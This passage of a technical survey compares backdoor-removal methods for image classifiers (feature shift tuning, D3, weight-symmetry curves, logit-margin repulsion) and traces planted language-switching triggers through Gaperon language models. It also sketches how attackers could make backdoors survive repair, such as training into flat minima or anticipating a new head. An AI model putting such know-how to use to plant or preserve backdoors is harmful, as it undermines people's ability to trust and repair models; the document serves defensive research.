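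FST failed on VGG19-BN, which ends in several linear layers, when Min and colleagues applied it only to the last of them. The other linear layers could presumably adapt to the new head while the features beneath them stayed largely the same. The team then applied the penalty to every linear layer of the classifier and added up the inner products. This reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 6.18%, although the Adaptive-Blend attack, described below, still had an ASR of 45.44%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.53% to 87.15%.

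### Results from 2023

Min and colleagues compared FST with four published types of defence:

- **ANP** removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances.
- **I-BAU** searches for input changes that fool the network and trains it to resist them.
- **FT+SAM** is the team's simplified version of sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which seeks weights whose loss stays low under small perturbations.
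- **NGF** fine-tunes with natural gradients, which scale each step by its effect on the network's predictions.

The attacks included the four from the earlier tests, plus WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class. Most poisoning rates were 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and the lowest was 0.15%. The table gives average ASR and then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

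| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.81 / 94.06 | 82.13 / 97.40 | 95.41 / 85.22 |
| ANP | 7.90 / 90.63 | 15.71 / 94.98 | not tested |
| I-BAU | 21.35 / 91.26 | 10.77 / 95.50 | 75.02 / 80.50 |
| FT+SAM | 22.09 / 92.07 | 22.68 / 96.18 | 58.47 / 81.25 |
| NGF | 15.00 / 91.11 | 21.47 / 97.47 | 45.39 / 78.62 |
| FST | 0.52 / 93.07 | 0.41 / 96.17 | 0.19 / 79.67 |

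Three of these averages differ from those printed in the paper, which do not match its individual results. The paper lists an average ASR for I-BAU of 54.46% on CIFAR-10 and 70.02% on Tiny-ImageNet, and an average clean accuracy for FT+SAM of 90.07% on CIFAR-10. The first error matters most because it raises FST's reported average lead over I-BAU across CIFAR-10 and GTSRB to 32.16 points, when the correct lead is about 15.6 points.

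FST was also the most consistent defence in these tests. Its highest ASR in any setting was 3.07% on CIFAR-10, 3.24% on GTSRB and 1.41% on Tiny-ImageNet. On GTSRB, it cut the ASR of the Blended attack to between 0.02% and 3.24%, whereas FE-tuning left it at 81.93% or higher. With FST, the ASR also stayed low as training on GTSRB continued, but it rose again with FE-tuning and FT-init.

Feature shift tuning's lead over ANP on CIFAR-10 is less general than the averages suggest. ANP left LC with an ASR of 98.17% at the 0.5% poisoning rate, and without this setting ANP's average ASR would be 2.9%. The comparison favoured ANP in one respect, because the team tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported results that combined a low ASR with good accuracy, whereas a real defender could not measure the ASR. FT+SAM may have been at a disadvantage because its code was not yet public and the team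 had to reimplement it.

FST lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points on GTSRB and 5.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where FE-tuning lowered it by almost 14 points. The paper describes FST's accuracy loss in large models as a limitation.

### Ablations and harder attacks

The penalty's own effect is clearest in tests of BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 5% and 1%. As α rose from 0 to 0.1, the ASR dropped quickly to below 5%. With larger values it stayed below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points. This tolerance to the choice of α is useful because the defender cannot measure the ASR and so cannot use it to tune α. The tolerance does not extend across tasks, however, since the team used an α 200 times smaller for Tiny-ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

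FST also kept the overall ASR below 2% with only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 0.1% of the training set. The team attributes this to the projection, which limits the possible heads. The calculation above does not explain this result. If the batch size and the number of passes stayed the same, 50 images would allow only ten updates, and the penalty would move an unused weight by less than a tenth of its old value.

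Adaptive-Blend is an attack that tries to keep triggered images from forming a separate group in the model's features. On CIFAR-10, the attacker adds the Blended trigger to 300 images, giving 150 the target label and leaving the other 150 correctly labelled. FST lowered the ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on GTSRB. It left a higher ASR for a similar attack with a patch trigger, lowering it from 54.23% to 5.42% when the attacker used 450 correctly labelled triggered images.

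The FST paper describes Adaptive-Blend as an adaptive attack on FST, but Adaptive-Blend was designed to evade defences that look for separate clusters, which FST does not do. A stricter test would use an attacker who knows about the penalty on the head and trains the backdoor to survive it.

The results were slightly worse on larger networks. FST left an average ASR of 2.68% on ResNet-50 and 2.72% on DenseNet-161. The LC attack at the 0.5% poisoning rate had the highest ASR on both networks, at 17.22% and 13.68% respectively.

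### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues largely confirmed the original results with a 2% clean set. At poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, the attack success rate after FST was at most 5.3% for BadNets, Blended and SSBA on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. But their own attack survived FST on every dataset they tried.

FST was less successful against WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in fine image detail. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after the repair was 5.2% to 13.8%, and clean accuracy fell from about 90% to between 74% and 80%. The team may have run a different method, because they describe FST as having a "sharpness-aware objective", and the original has none.

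FST performed much worse in two other comparisons. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean set of 1%. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) used a clean set of 5%, with the original FST implementation and values of α. The table shows the results for the two oldest attacks, all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, with BadNets first.

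| Comparison | Poisoning rate | Clean set | BadNets, ASR after FST | Blended, ASR after FST | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 5% | 2% | 0.00% | 3.07% | 0.9 / 2.0 |
| Min and colleagues | 10% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.34% | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 2% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 2.0 / gain of 0.6 |
| *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | 5% | 1% | 13.10% | 100% | 0.7 / 1.0 |
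| Iwahana and colleagues | 10% | 5% | 100% | 36.19% | 0.3 / 0.2 |

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness*, FST still did better than vanilla fine-tuning against several attacks. The ASR after FST was 13.11% for LC and 1.19% for Adaptive-Blend, compared with 88.52% and 98.73% after vanilla fine-tuning. Oddly, FST removed Adaptive-Blend but had no effect on Blended, the simpler attack that Adaptive-Blend is based on. This doesn't fit the idea that mixed features make a backdoor hard to remove.

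Iwahana and colleagues also tested four other attacks. Averaged over all six, FST left an ASR of 39.93% on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning left 2.02%, and shared adversarial unlearning, which trains the network against input changes that fool it, left 1.14%. FST had ranked above sharpness-aware fine-tuning in the 2023 test, but that test used a simplified version of sharpness-aware fine-tuning. The team was promoting its own defence, but had no obvious reason to favour these two over FST.

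FST did little better with other networks and datasets. On ResNet-50, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 21.46%, but the ASR for BadNets was still 84.20%. On GTSRB, the average was 35.53%, and BadNets reached 100%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where this team trained a ResNet-18 instead of a pretrained Swin, FST reduced the ASR to below 0.5% for Blended and WaNet but only to 30.51% for BadNets. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by more than eight points for all three attacks.

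Neither the size of the clean set nor the poisoning rate can explain the disagreement, since the worst BadNets results came from the largest clean set, and Min and colleagues had near-zero ASRs at 10% poisoning. A more likely reason on CIFAR-10 is that FST changed the network too little. In the runs by Iwahana and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.0 point in the original tests. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because on GTSRB it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points and BadNets survived completely.

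Iwahana and colleagues also used a different trigger for BadNets, a picture of a sunflower instead of the checkerboard patch in the original tests. A colourful flower may share more features with ordinary images than a checkerboard does. Clean training would then be more likely to rebuild some of the features that the trigger uses, and the three-feature argument is weakest in that case. Nobody tested this explanation in these comparisons.

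How the attacker trained the model may also affect FST's results, as it did for vanilla fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule of that training, the measured effect of sharpness-aware fine-tuning on clean accuracy shifted by more than three points for both BadNets and WaNet. In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, FST's clean accuracy was 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than that of the four published defences, so a different schedule might change the ranking.

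A defender may also have worse clean data than these experiments assume. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defences, including FST, using clean sets of original training images, unused images from the same source, or synthetic, brightened or external images. As a group, the fine-tuning defences reduced clean accuracy much more when the images differed from the training data. But such images sometimes helped remove the backdoor, probably because they pushed the weights further from their poisoned values.

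## What does pushing the weights away from the poisoned model achieve?

Distance-driven detoxification (D3), a method from Wei and colleagues, fine-tunes a network on clean images while maximizing its distance from the poisoned weights. At its default settings, D3 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of seven standard backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 1.31% or less. But distance alone does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

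### Going past the fine-tuned weights

The idea for D3 came from an experiment on vanilla fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues took PreAct-ResNet18 networks with four backdoors: BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. They fine-tuned each network on all the clean images they had, so that a lack of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line through the two sets of weights:

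θ(t) = θ_poisoned + t·(θ_tuned − θ_poisoned)

At t = 0 the network has its poisoned weights, and at t = 1 it has the fine-tuned ones. At t = 2 every weight has moved twice as far as fine-tuning moved it. The team only measured the losses at each point along this line, without training the network further.

For every attack except BadNets, the clean loss fell steadily from t = 0 to t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed low and flat. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning apparently moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

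The result for Input-aware is surprising because vanilla fine-tuning on far fewer clean images lowered its ASR to 1.72% in the same paper's main comparison. The two runs probably used different training settings.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the poisoned weights lie in a "backdoor region", a neighbourhood in which the backdoor loss stays below some threshold, and that a defender should move the weights out of it. But the experiment only tested the direction in which clean training had moved the weights, so it provides no evidence that an equally long step in another direction would remove the backdoor.

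### Why should the backdoor loss rise?

Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order Taylor expansion. Let d be the step from the poisoned to the fine-tuned weights, g the gradient of the backdoor loss L at the poisoned weights, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Close to the poisoned weights,

L(θ(t)) ≈ L(θ_poisoned) + t·gᵀd + ½t²·dᵀHd

The team assumes that the poisoned weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss. Then g is zero and H is positive semidefinite, so dᵀHd is never negative. Only the last term remains, so the backdoor loss should grow with the square of t.

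Under this argument, dᵀHd can be zero, in which case the expansion gives no rise. Suppose a backdoor runs through a single hidden neuron, with a weight a from the patch to the neuron and a weight b from the neuron to the airplane score. If the backdoor loss is (ab − 1)² and the poisoned weights are a = 1 and b = 1, moving them to (2, 1/2), (4, 1/4) and so on keeps the product at 1 and the loss at zero, however far the weights go.

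The weights of real networks can also change a lot without the networks losing what they have learned. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes low-loss solutions as a single connected region, in which a large part of the network can change while its predictions stay good.

The expansion also holds only near the poisoned weights, and it does not match the measured curve. If the loss grew with the square of t, a quarter of the rise at t = 2 would already appear at t = 1, but Wei and colleagues found the loss still flat there.

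The single-neuron backdoor can produce a curve more like theirs. Suppose fine-tuning moves (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). The product falls to 0.75, and the loss is only 0.06. Moving twice as far in the same direction gives weights of (2, 0), a product of zero and a loss of 1. In this direction dᵀHd is zero and the loss grows with the fourth power of t, so a second-order expansion misses the whole increase.

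The assumption that g is zero is doubtful too. Poisoned training minimizes the sum of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, so at the minimum the two gradients must cancel but need not be zero. If they are not, a small step that lowers the clean loss would raise the backdoor loss, which would help the defender. The flat stretch up to t = 1 suggests this effect is weak. Wei and colleagues offer the expansion only as a conceptual aid and leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

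### How D3 works

D3 starts from a constrained problem:

maximize the distance between θ and θ_poisoned, subject to clean loss ≤ ε

The team made three changes to turn this into a usable method.

The first deals with overfitting. A network that moves far from its trained weights can fit a small clean set and still do badly on new images. D3 therefore measures the distance on only one or a few layers, by default the linear ones, while the other layers still train. In PreAct-ResNet18, the only linear layer is the output head, with 512 features and 10 classes. Wei and colleagues also tried measuring the distance on nine convolutional layers, one at a time. D3 removed the backdoor in each case, but choosing a middle layer lowered clean accuracy.

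The second change rescales the selected weights to their original length after every step, as feature shift tuning (FST) does. Otherwise the head's weights could move away from the poisoned model's just by increasing in length.

The third change replaces the limit on the clean loss, which is hard to enforce exactly, with a penalty. With w for the current head and w_old for the poisoned one, D3 minimizes

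−‖w − w_old‖ + λ·max(0, clean loss − ε), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

The penalty is zero while the clean loss is below ε and grows in proportion to the excess above it. The defaults are λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. A cross-entropy loss of 0.1 means that the network gives the true class a probability of at least 90% on average. This guarantees an accuracy of only about 86%, not above 90% as the paper states, because a misclassified image may add as little as 0.69 to the total loss.

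While the loss on a batch of clean images is below ε, only the distance term changes the weights. It turns the head away from the poisoned model's head and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Once this raises the loss above ε, the gradient of the clean loss returns and corrects both the head and the extractor. D3 therefore keeps creating the errors on clean images that vanilla fine-tuning lacks.

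D3 starts from the poisoned head without resetting anything. The distance is zero there and its gradient has no defined direction, so the first clean updates must set the direction. The distance term then pushes the head further that way. This resembles the path experiment, at least early in training.

### How are the penalties of D3 and FST related?

FST penalizes the inner product of the new and old heads, while D3 rewards the distance between them. For two heads of equal length C,

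‖w − w_old‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_old⟩ = 2C²(1 − cosine)

Both penalties therefore favour the same head, −w_old, which lies at the maximum distance of 2C from w_old. A random reset already moves the head about 1.41C, or 71% of the maximum.

Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of D3 that uses the head, sets ε to zero and takes the negative inner product as its distance. FST's α of 0.2 then corresponds to a λ of 5. Their description leaves out FST's initial reset, which matters because the two penalties differ in strength at different points. The next table shows how quickly each penalty falls as the head turns away from the old one at constant length.

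| Position of the new head | Cosine | Distance | Push from FST | Push from D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to the old head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perpendicular, as after a reset | 0 | 1.41C | αC | 0.71 |
| Opposite to the old head | −1 | 2C | 0 | 0 |

FST's push is almost zero when the head is near its old weights and strongest after the head is reset. D3 can work without a reset because its push is strongest near the old weights.

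The two-feature example shows how quickly clean training can turn a reset head back toward the old one without a penalty. Clean airplanes lie at (3, 0) and clean frogs at (0, 3). The old head has weights (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 1) for frog, and the reset head has random weights (−1, 1) for airplane and (1, 0) for frog. The cosine between the two heads is −0.41.

Training only the random head for one gradient step on one airplane and one frog, with a learning rate of 1, changes its weights to about (0.50, −0.43) for airplane and (−0.50, 1.43) for frog, and raises the cosine to 0.83. The clean gradient adds airplane features to the airplane weights and frog features to the frog weights, which is roughly how the old head formed. As long as the features don't change, fitting a new head to them tends to bring the old head back.

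### Results on CIFAR-10

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on PreAct-ResNet18 with a 10% poisoning rate, a 5% clean set, and the attack and defence settings of *BackdoorBench*. The low-frequency attack in the table adds a smooth pattern. FT-SAM is sharpness-aware fine-tuning, and SAU is shared adversarial unlearning. All figures are percentages, and all rows except the last give the ASR.

| Attack | Before repair | Vanilla fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU | D3 |
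|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.48 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 96.11 | 11.61 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 17.10 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Low-frequency | 99.28 | 78.44 | 6.89 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 2.37 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 74.79 | 3.20 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Average ASR | 96.91 | 38.86 | 3.91 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
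| Average clean accuracy | 91.04 | 92.09 | 92.46 | 89.91 | 91.93 |

Vanilla fine-tuning was enough to defend against BadNets, Input-aware and SIG, so D3's advantage over it comes from the other four attacks. D3 matched SAU's low ASRs and kept two points more clean accuracy. FT-SAM had slightly higher accuracy than D3 but left more of the Blended and low-frequency backdoors.

D3 also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, where resetting the head and then applying ordinary fine-tuning often fails. It left ASRs of 0.68% for BadNets, 0.24% for Blended and 1.28% for the low-frequency attack. With a clean set of 1%, the ASR stayed below 3% for the three attacks tested, but clean accuracy against BadNets fell from 91.32% to 88.57%. Using 2,500 synthetic images as the clean set worked about as well as using real ones.

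Results on other networks and datasets were similar. Wei and colleagues report that D3 reduced the average ASR to 0.10% on GTSRB, compared with 18.37% for FT-SAM, and to 2.98% on VGG19-BN. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they doubled the clean set to 10% and changed λ and ε. D3 then reduced the ASR for Blended to 4.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, while FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 12.35% and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. In a small test on two text classifiers with a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, D3 lowered the ASR from 88.93% on one and 96.68% on the other to below 1.4% on both.

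These results depend on λ, which sets how strongly the clean loss limits how far the weights move from the poisoned model. The table shows the effect of λ on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The averages are over the BadNets, Blended and WaNet attacks.

| λ | Blended, ASR | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 90.02 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 92.12 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 92.40 |
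| 30 | 4.28 | 2.27 | 92.42 |
| 40 | 23.36 | 9.40 | 92.49 |

Increasing λ from 10 to 40 raised clean accuracy by less than 0.4 points and partly restored the Blended backdoor. At λ = 40, a clean-loss gradient one fortieth as strong as the distance push is enough to stop the head from turning, so the head probably stays closer to its old position. The threshold ε matters less, as the average ASR only ranged from 0.84% to 0.18% between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5.

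Wei and colleagues suggest a λ of 1 to 10 for simple tasks and 10 to 100 for complex ones. A defender following this advice on a complex task could easily pick a λ at which some backdoors survive, and could not detect them from clean accuracy.

### Backdoors trained into flat minima

An attacker who expects a repair based on fine-tuning can make the backdoor harder to remove. Wei and colleagues simulated this with sharpness-aware minimization. At each training step, this method looks for the small weight change that raises the loss most, then lowers the loss at that point. The perturbation budget limits the size of this change. Training leads to a flat minimum, where the loss on both clean and triggered images stays low even if the weights move somewhat.

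The team compared D3 with five other repairs, including Super-FT, which begins fine-tuning with a high learning rate and then lowers it, and NFT, which trains masks over the neurons instead of training the weights. The table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Repair | BadNets, budget 1 | BadNets, budget 3 | Blended, budget 1 | Blended, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
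| None | 96.43 | 95.60 | 99.73 | 99.78 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 26.30 | 71.24 | 71.80 | 82.17 |
| FT-SAM | 17.74 | 54.79 | 72.71 | 91.93 |
| Super-FT | 46.35 | 73.15 | 88.68 | 95.23 |
| NFT | 32.58 | 68.75 | 56.78 | 93.58 |
| FST | 1.43 | 4.01 | 3.56 | 12.64 |
| D3 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.14 | 2.74 |

FT-SAM's collapse makes sense, because it searches for flat regions and the attacker has already put the backdoor in one. The only repairs that still worked were FST and D3, the two that penalize closeness to the old head. This is some of the best evidence that the penalty itself matters. It is also a point in favor of FST, which did badly in two of the later comparisons.

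But this attacker only flattened the loss and did not train against D3. A more determined attacker could simulate the departing head during poisoning. They could also train the extractor to give patched frog images the same features as airplane images, which would defeat any new head.

### Can two distant networks be the same?

Reordering the hidden neurons of a network moves its weights a long way without changing its behaviour. Suppose a network has two inputs, one for how much an image looks like an airplane and one for the patch. Hidden neuron 1 copies the first input and hidden neuron 2 copies the second. The airplane score is

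1 × neuron 1 + 5 × neuron 2

so the patch raises the score strongly. Now swap the neurons, so that neuron 1 copies the patch and neuron 2 copies the airplane input, and swap their weights in the score as well:

5 × neuron 1 + 1 × neuron 2

The six weights have changed from (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 5) to (0, 1, 1, 0, 5, 1), but every input gets the same score as before and the backdoor works exactly as well. Both lists have a length of 5.3, and the distance between them is 6. D3 keeps the length fixed, but that does not prevent the weights from moving this far while the backdoor stays intact.

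The same holds for deep networks. In Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, a matrix P that reorders the neurons of each layer turns the weights W of layer l into

P_l W P_{l−1}ᵀ

The matrix on the right undoes the reordering of the previous layer, so the output stays the same. Reordering the last layer of features also reorders the columns of the output head. If the head's weights for different features are roughly uncorrelated, a random reordering moves the head by about 1.41C, the same distance as a random reset.

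Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a solution by accident, because halfway through a swap the neurons are mixed and the clean loss is usually high. Peng and colleagues use this difficulty for a defence. They make a reordered copy of the poisoned network, which has the same backdoor, and choose the order that makes its hidden features differ most from the original's. They then keep both networks fixed and join them with a curve that bends towards a third, trainable set of weights. Training on clean images lowers the clean loss along the curve, while the backdoor loss rises between the two ends.

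The defender takes a network from 40% of the way along the curve. Its accuracy on clean data has dropped, so in a second stage the defender puts its neurons back in matching order and trains another curve from the poisoned network to this one. The defender repeats both stages three times.

At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR of the Blended attack from 94.88% to 12.46% and clean accuracy from 93.76% to 91.12%. An older method that draws the curve between the poisoned network and a lightly fine-tuned version of it left an ASR of 93.10%. The reordered copy is no safer than the original, so the improvement must come from clean training in the region between those two networks. Clean accuracy fell more on a 100-class version of ImageNet, by four to nine points against most attacks.

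Research on unlearning in language models also suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) studied 30 models that had been trained or pruned to forget certain facts. They fine-tuned the models again and measured how much of the forgotten knowledge returned. Distance from the original weights predicted this poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The team's own measure, which compares how much a change affects weights that matter for the forgotten facts with how much it affects weights that matter for everything else, had a correlation of −0.78. Excluding the models pruned by the team's own method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the team's measure. Random noise can also move the weights far from the original, but it does so by damaging the model.

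A defender with triggered examples could choose which direction to push the weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) fine-tunes the poisoned model on such examples, treats the resulting change in the weights as the backdoor's direction, and subtracts it. D3 has no triggered examples, so it depends on clean training to make the move away from the poisoned weights useful.

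### Pushing outputs instead of weights

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the distance between weights out of the objective and pushes the network's scores away from the target class. The method first finds that class by training the network to get clean images wrong until accuracy is close to chance, then picking the class with the highest average log-probability. This identified the target class correctly in all the paper's tests.

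The main training phase uses clean images from every other class. If z_c is the score of the suspected target class c, the central penalty for each image is

max(0, z_c − highest other score + m)

The penalty disappears only when the target class trails the best other class by at least m, which the team sets to 3. The ordinary classification loss still applies to these images, and a smaller term penalizes any image whose true class leads by less than 0.5. In a second phase, the method deletes from the head the features whose weights for the target class changed most during the first phase, then fine-tunes the network on all classes.

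*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* also derives a condition under which this must work. Suppose the trigger shifts an image's feature vector by v. Its effect on the gap between the target class and the best other class b is then at most

(w_c − w_b)·v ≤ ‖w_c − w_b‖·‖v‖

If m exceeds the largest value of the right-hand side over all images, the model cannot classify any triggered image as the target class. A defender without the trigger cannot calculate this value, so the choice of 3 is based on experiments.

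A margin of 3 can be too small to stop the backdoor. In the earlier three-feature example, a clean frog scores 0 for airplane and 3 for frog, so the penalty is already zero. The patch adds 5 to the airplane score, so the backdoor still works. Doubling the whole head would widen the margin to 6 but would also double the patch's effect to 10.

Gradient descent on clean frogs behaves better than this because it changes only the weights of active features. With m = 6, it could move the frog feature's weight to −0.5 for airplane and 1.5 for frog. A patched frog then scores 3.5 for airplane and 4.5 for frog, so the backdoor fails even though the patch feature's weight is still 1. The second phase would not delete the patch feature either, because its weight never changed. FST and D3 do change weights like this one.

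In real networks, the first phase changed the trigger's effect on the features as well as the margin. The team measured a smaller trigger-induced shift in the features after training, and the shift that remained pointed less towards the target class.

With a clean set of 1%, Yang and colleagues lowered the average ASR of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On 12 classes of ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 94.18% to 0.68%. The method also worked against backdoors that stay inactive until the model is compressed. Against one that activates after the weights are rounded to 8 bits, it lowered the ASR from 99.73% to 0.47%. The comparison did not include FST or D3, so it does not show whether pushing outputs works better than pushing weights.

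An ablation with a low learning rate supports the idea that the margin helps. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.70% with the ordinary loss alone. Adding the central penalty and dropping the target class from the classification loss reduced the ASR to 69.57% with a margin of 1, 35.97% with 5 and 4.84% with 10. But replacing the central penalty with the smaller term also lowered the ASR to 9.83%, so the margin against the target class was not the only thing that helped. On a vision transformer, the same replacement left an ASR of 64.91%.

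A repaired network could have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. After the repair, a VGG16 network with the Blended backdoor had an ASR of 0.30%, but it correctly classified only 70.70% of triggered images, compared with 92.20% of clean ones. For BadNets, whose small patch hides little of the image, the figure for triggered images was 89.98%.

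## Where in a network does a backdoor sit?

Backdoors have no fixed place in a network. Researchers have traced them to late layers, to early layers and to many small contributions across a model. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) deliberately trained one into the early layers in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. A repair that resets only part of a network may therefore miss the backdoor, because the attacker's weights elsewhere survive the reset and training on clean data may not change them.

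Each possible location implies a different repair:

| Suspected location | What to reset | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output head | The last linear layer | The extractor may already give triggered inputs the features of the target class |
| Late layers | The top few layers and the head | An attacker can use lower layers instead |
| Early layers | The bottom layers | All later layers depend on them, so retraining probably needs far more clean data |
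| A few neurons or attention heads | Only those parts | The defender must find them without knowing the trigger |
| A direction spread over many layers | No single part; the defender must subtract the direction or move many weights | Finding the direction usually takes triggered examples |

### How researchers locate a backdoor

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zeros or another uninformative value and check whether the trigger still works. If it stops working, the component was necessary for the backdoor.

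Activation patching works the other way round. Researchers run the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger destroyed, for example by random noise. They then repeat the second run but copy in one component's activation from the first. If s is the model's preference for the attacker's output over the normal one, the component's contribution is

(s_patched − s_destroyed) / (s_triggered − s_destroyed)

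If s is 6 with the trigger, −4 without it and 1 after patching, that component restored half of the effect.

Ablation and patching change activations, which the network recomputes for every input. A reset changes the stored weights, so it shows more directly which weights a defender needs to change. But a network with a randomly reset layer barely works, and the retraining it needs can change the other layers too. Qin and colleagues avoided this by freezing the feature extractor while they reset and retrained the head. This roughly halved the Blended trigger's attack success rate (ASR), so the backdoor depended on both the old head and the extractor.

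The D3 experiments by Wei and colleagues are harder to interpret. Pushing any one of nine convolutional layers away from its poisoned weights removed the backdoor, but the rest of the network was training at the same time, so this doesn't mean that all nine layers stored it.

### Necessary parts and stored weights

A component can be necessary for a backdoor without storing any of it. Suppose one neuron in the middle of a network collects all the evidence for an airplane:

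neuron = 1 × airplane shape + 5 × patch

The airplane score is this neuron's output times a weight v = 1. A clean airplane has a shape value of 3 and scores 3 for airplane. A patched frog has a shape value of 0 and a patch value of 1, so it scores 5 for airplane, higher than its frog score of 3.

Setting v to zero stops the backdoor, so an ablation test would mark v as critical. But zeroing v also stops the network from recognizing airplanes. If the defender resets v to 0.1 and trains it on clean images, v grows back towards 1 because the network needs it to recognize real airplanes, and the patched frog again scores about 5. The attacker added the weight of 5 on the patch. No clean image contains the patch, so that weight gets no gradient and never changes.

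Ablating neurons one at a time can also miss ones that store the backdoor. If two neurons each add 5 to the airplane score when they detect the patch, removing either one leaves a score of 5, still above the frog's 3. Neither neuron would seem to matter, although together they store the whole backdoor.

### A trigger traced through a language model

The most detailed account of where a backdoor sits comes from Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French language model whose makers planted harmless triggers during its original training. A trigger of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French 98.9% of the time.

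Gaperon is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into pieces called tokens. In each of its 32 layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which carries information up to the output head.

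The trigger's effect passes through the model in three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the nine trigger tokens into a signal at the last position of the text. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect when patched, and the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%.
2. The signal then travels through the middle of the model, where no MLP seems to add to it. Simple classifiers that recognize French in the activations of ordinary text label this signal as English for much of the way.
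3. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. Patching this MLP alone restored about 62% of the effect.

Destroying the last position's activation at any layer stopped the trigger from working, but it also harmed the model's normal abilities. Layer 20 would therefore look critical in an ablation test, even though its weights seem to do little more than pass the signal along. The last position also has no weights of its own to reset, because the same weights process every position in the text.

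The last layer's MLP is a more plausible target, but resetting it might not be enough. Kulumba and colleagues think it handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. If so, retraining a new MLP on clean French text could restore the backdoor, just as retraining v did in the example. If the signal differs from ordinary French, nothing in the clean text would train the new MLP to respond to it. The evidence for such a difference is mixed, since the team found no stable "French direction" in those middle layers to compare the signal with.

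The backdoor starts early in models of several sizes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In all three, the trigger's signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

They also ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the trigger's effect and, separately, to choosing the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, when chance would give almost no overlap. The backdoor apparently reuses heads that the model needs for ordinary language use, so removing them could damage it. Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at continuing in German, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models,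 even though patching had singled out these heads. The team suspects that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

A part of the model that responds strongly to the trigger may have little influence on the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They looked for directions active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests, then deleted them while the model ran.

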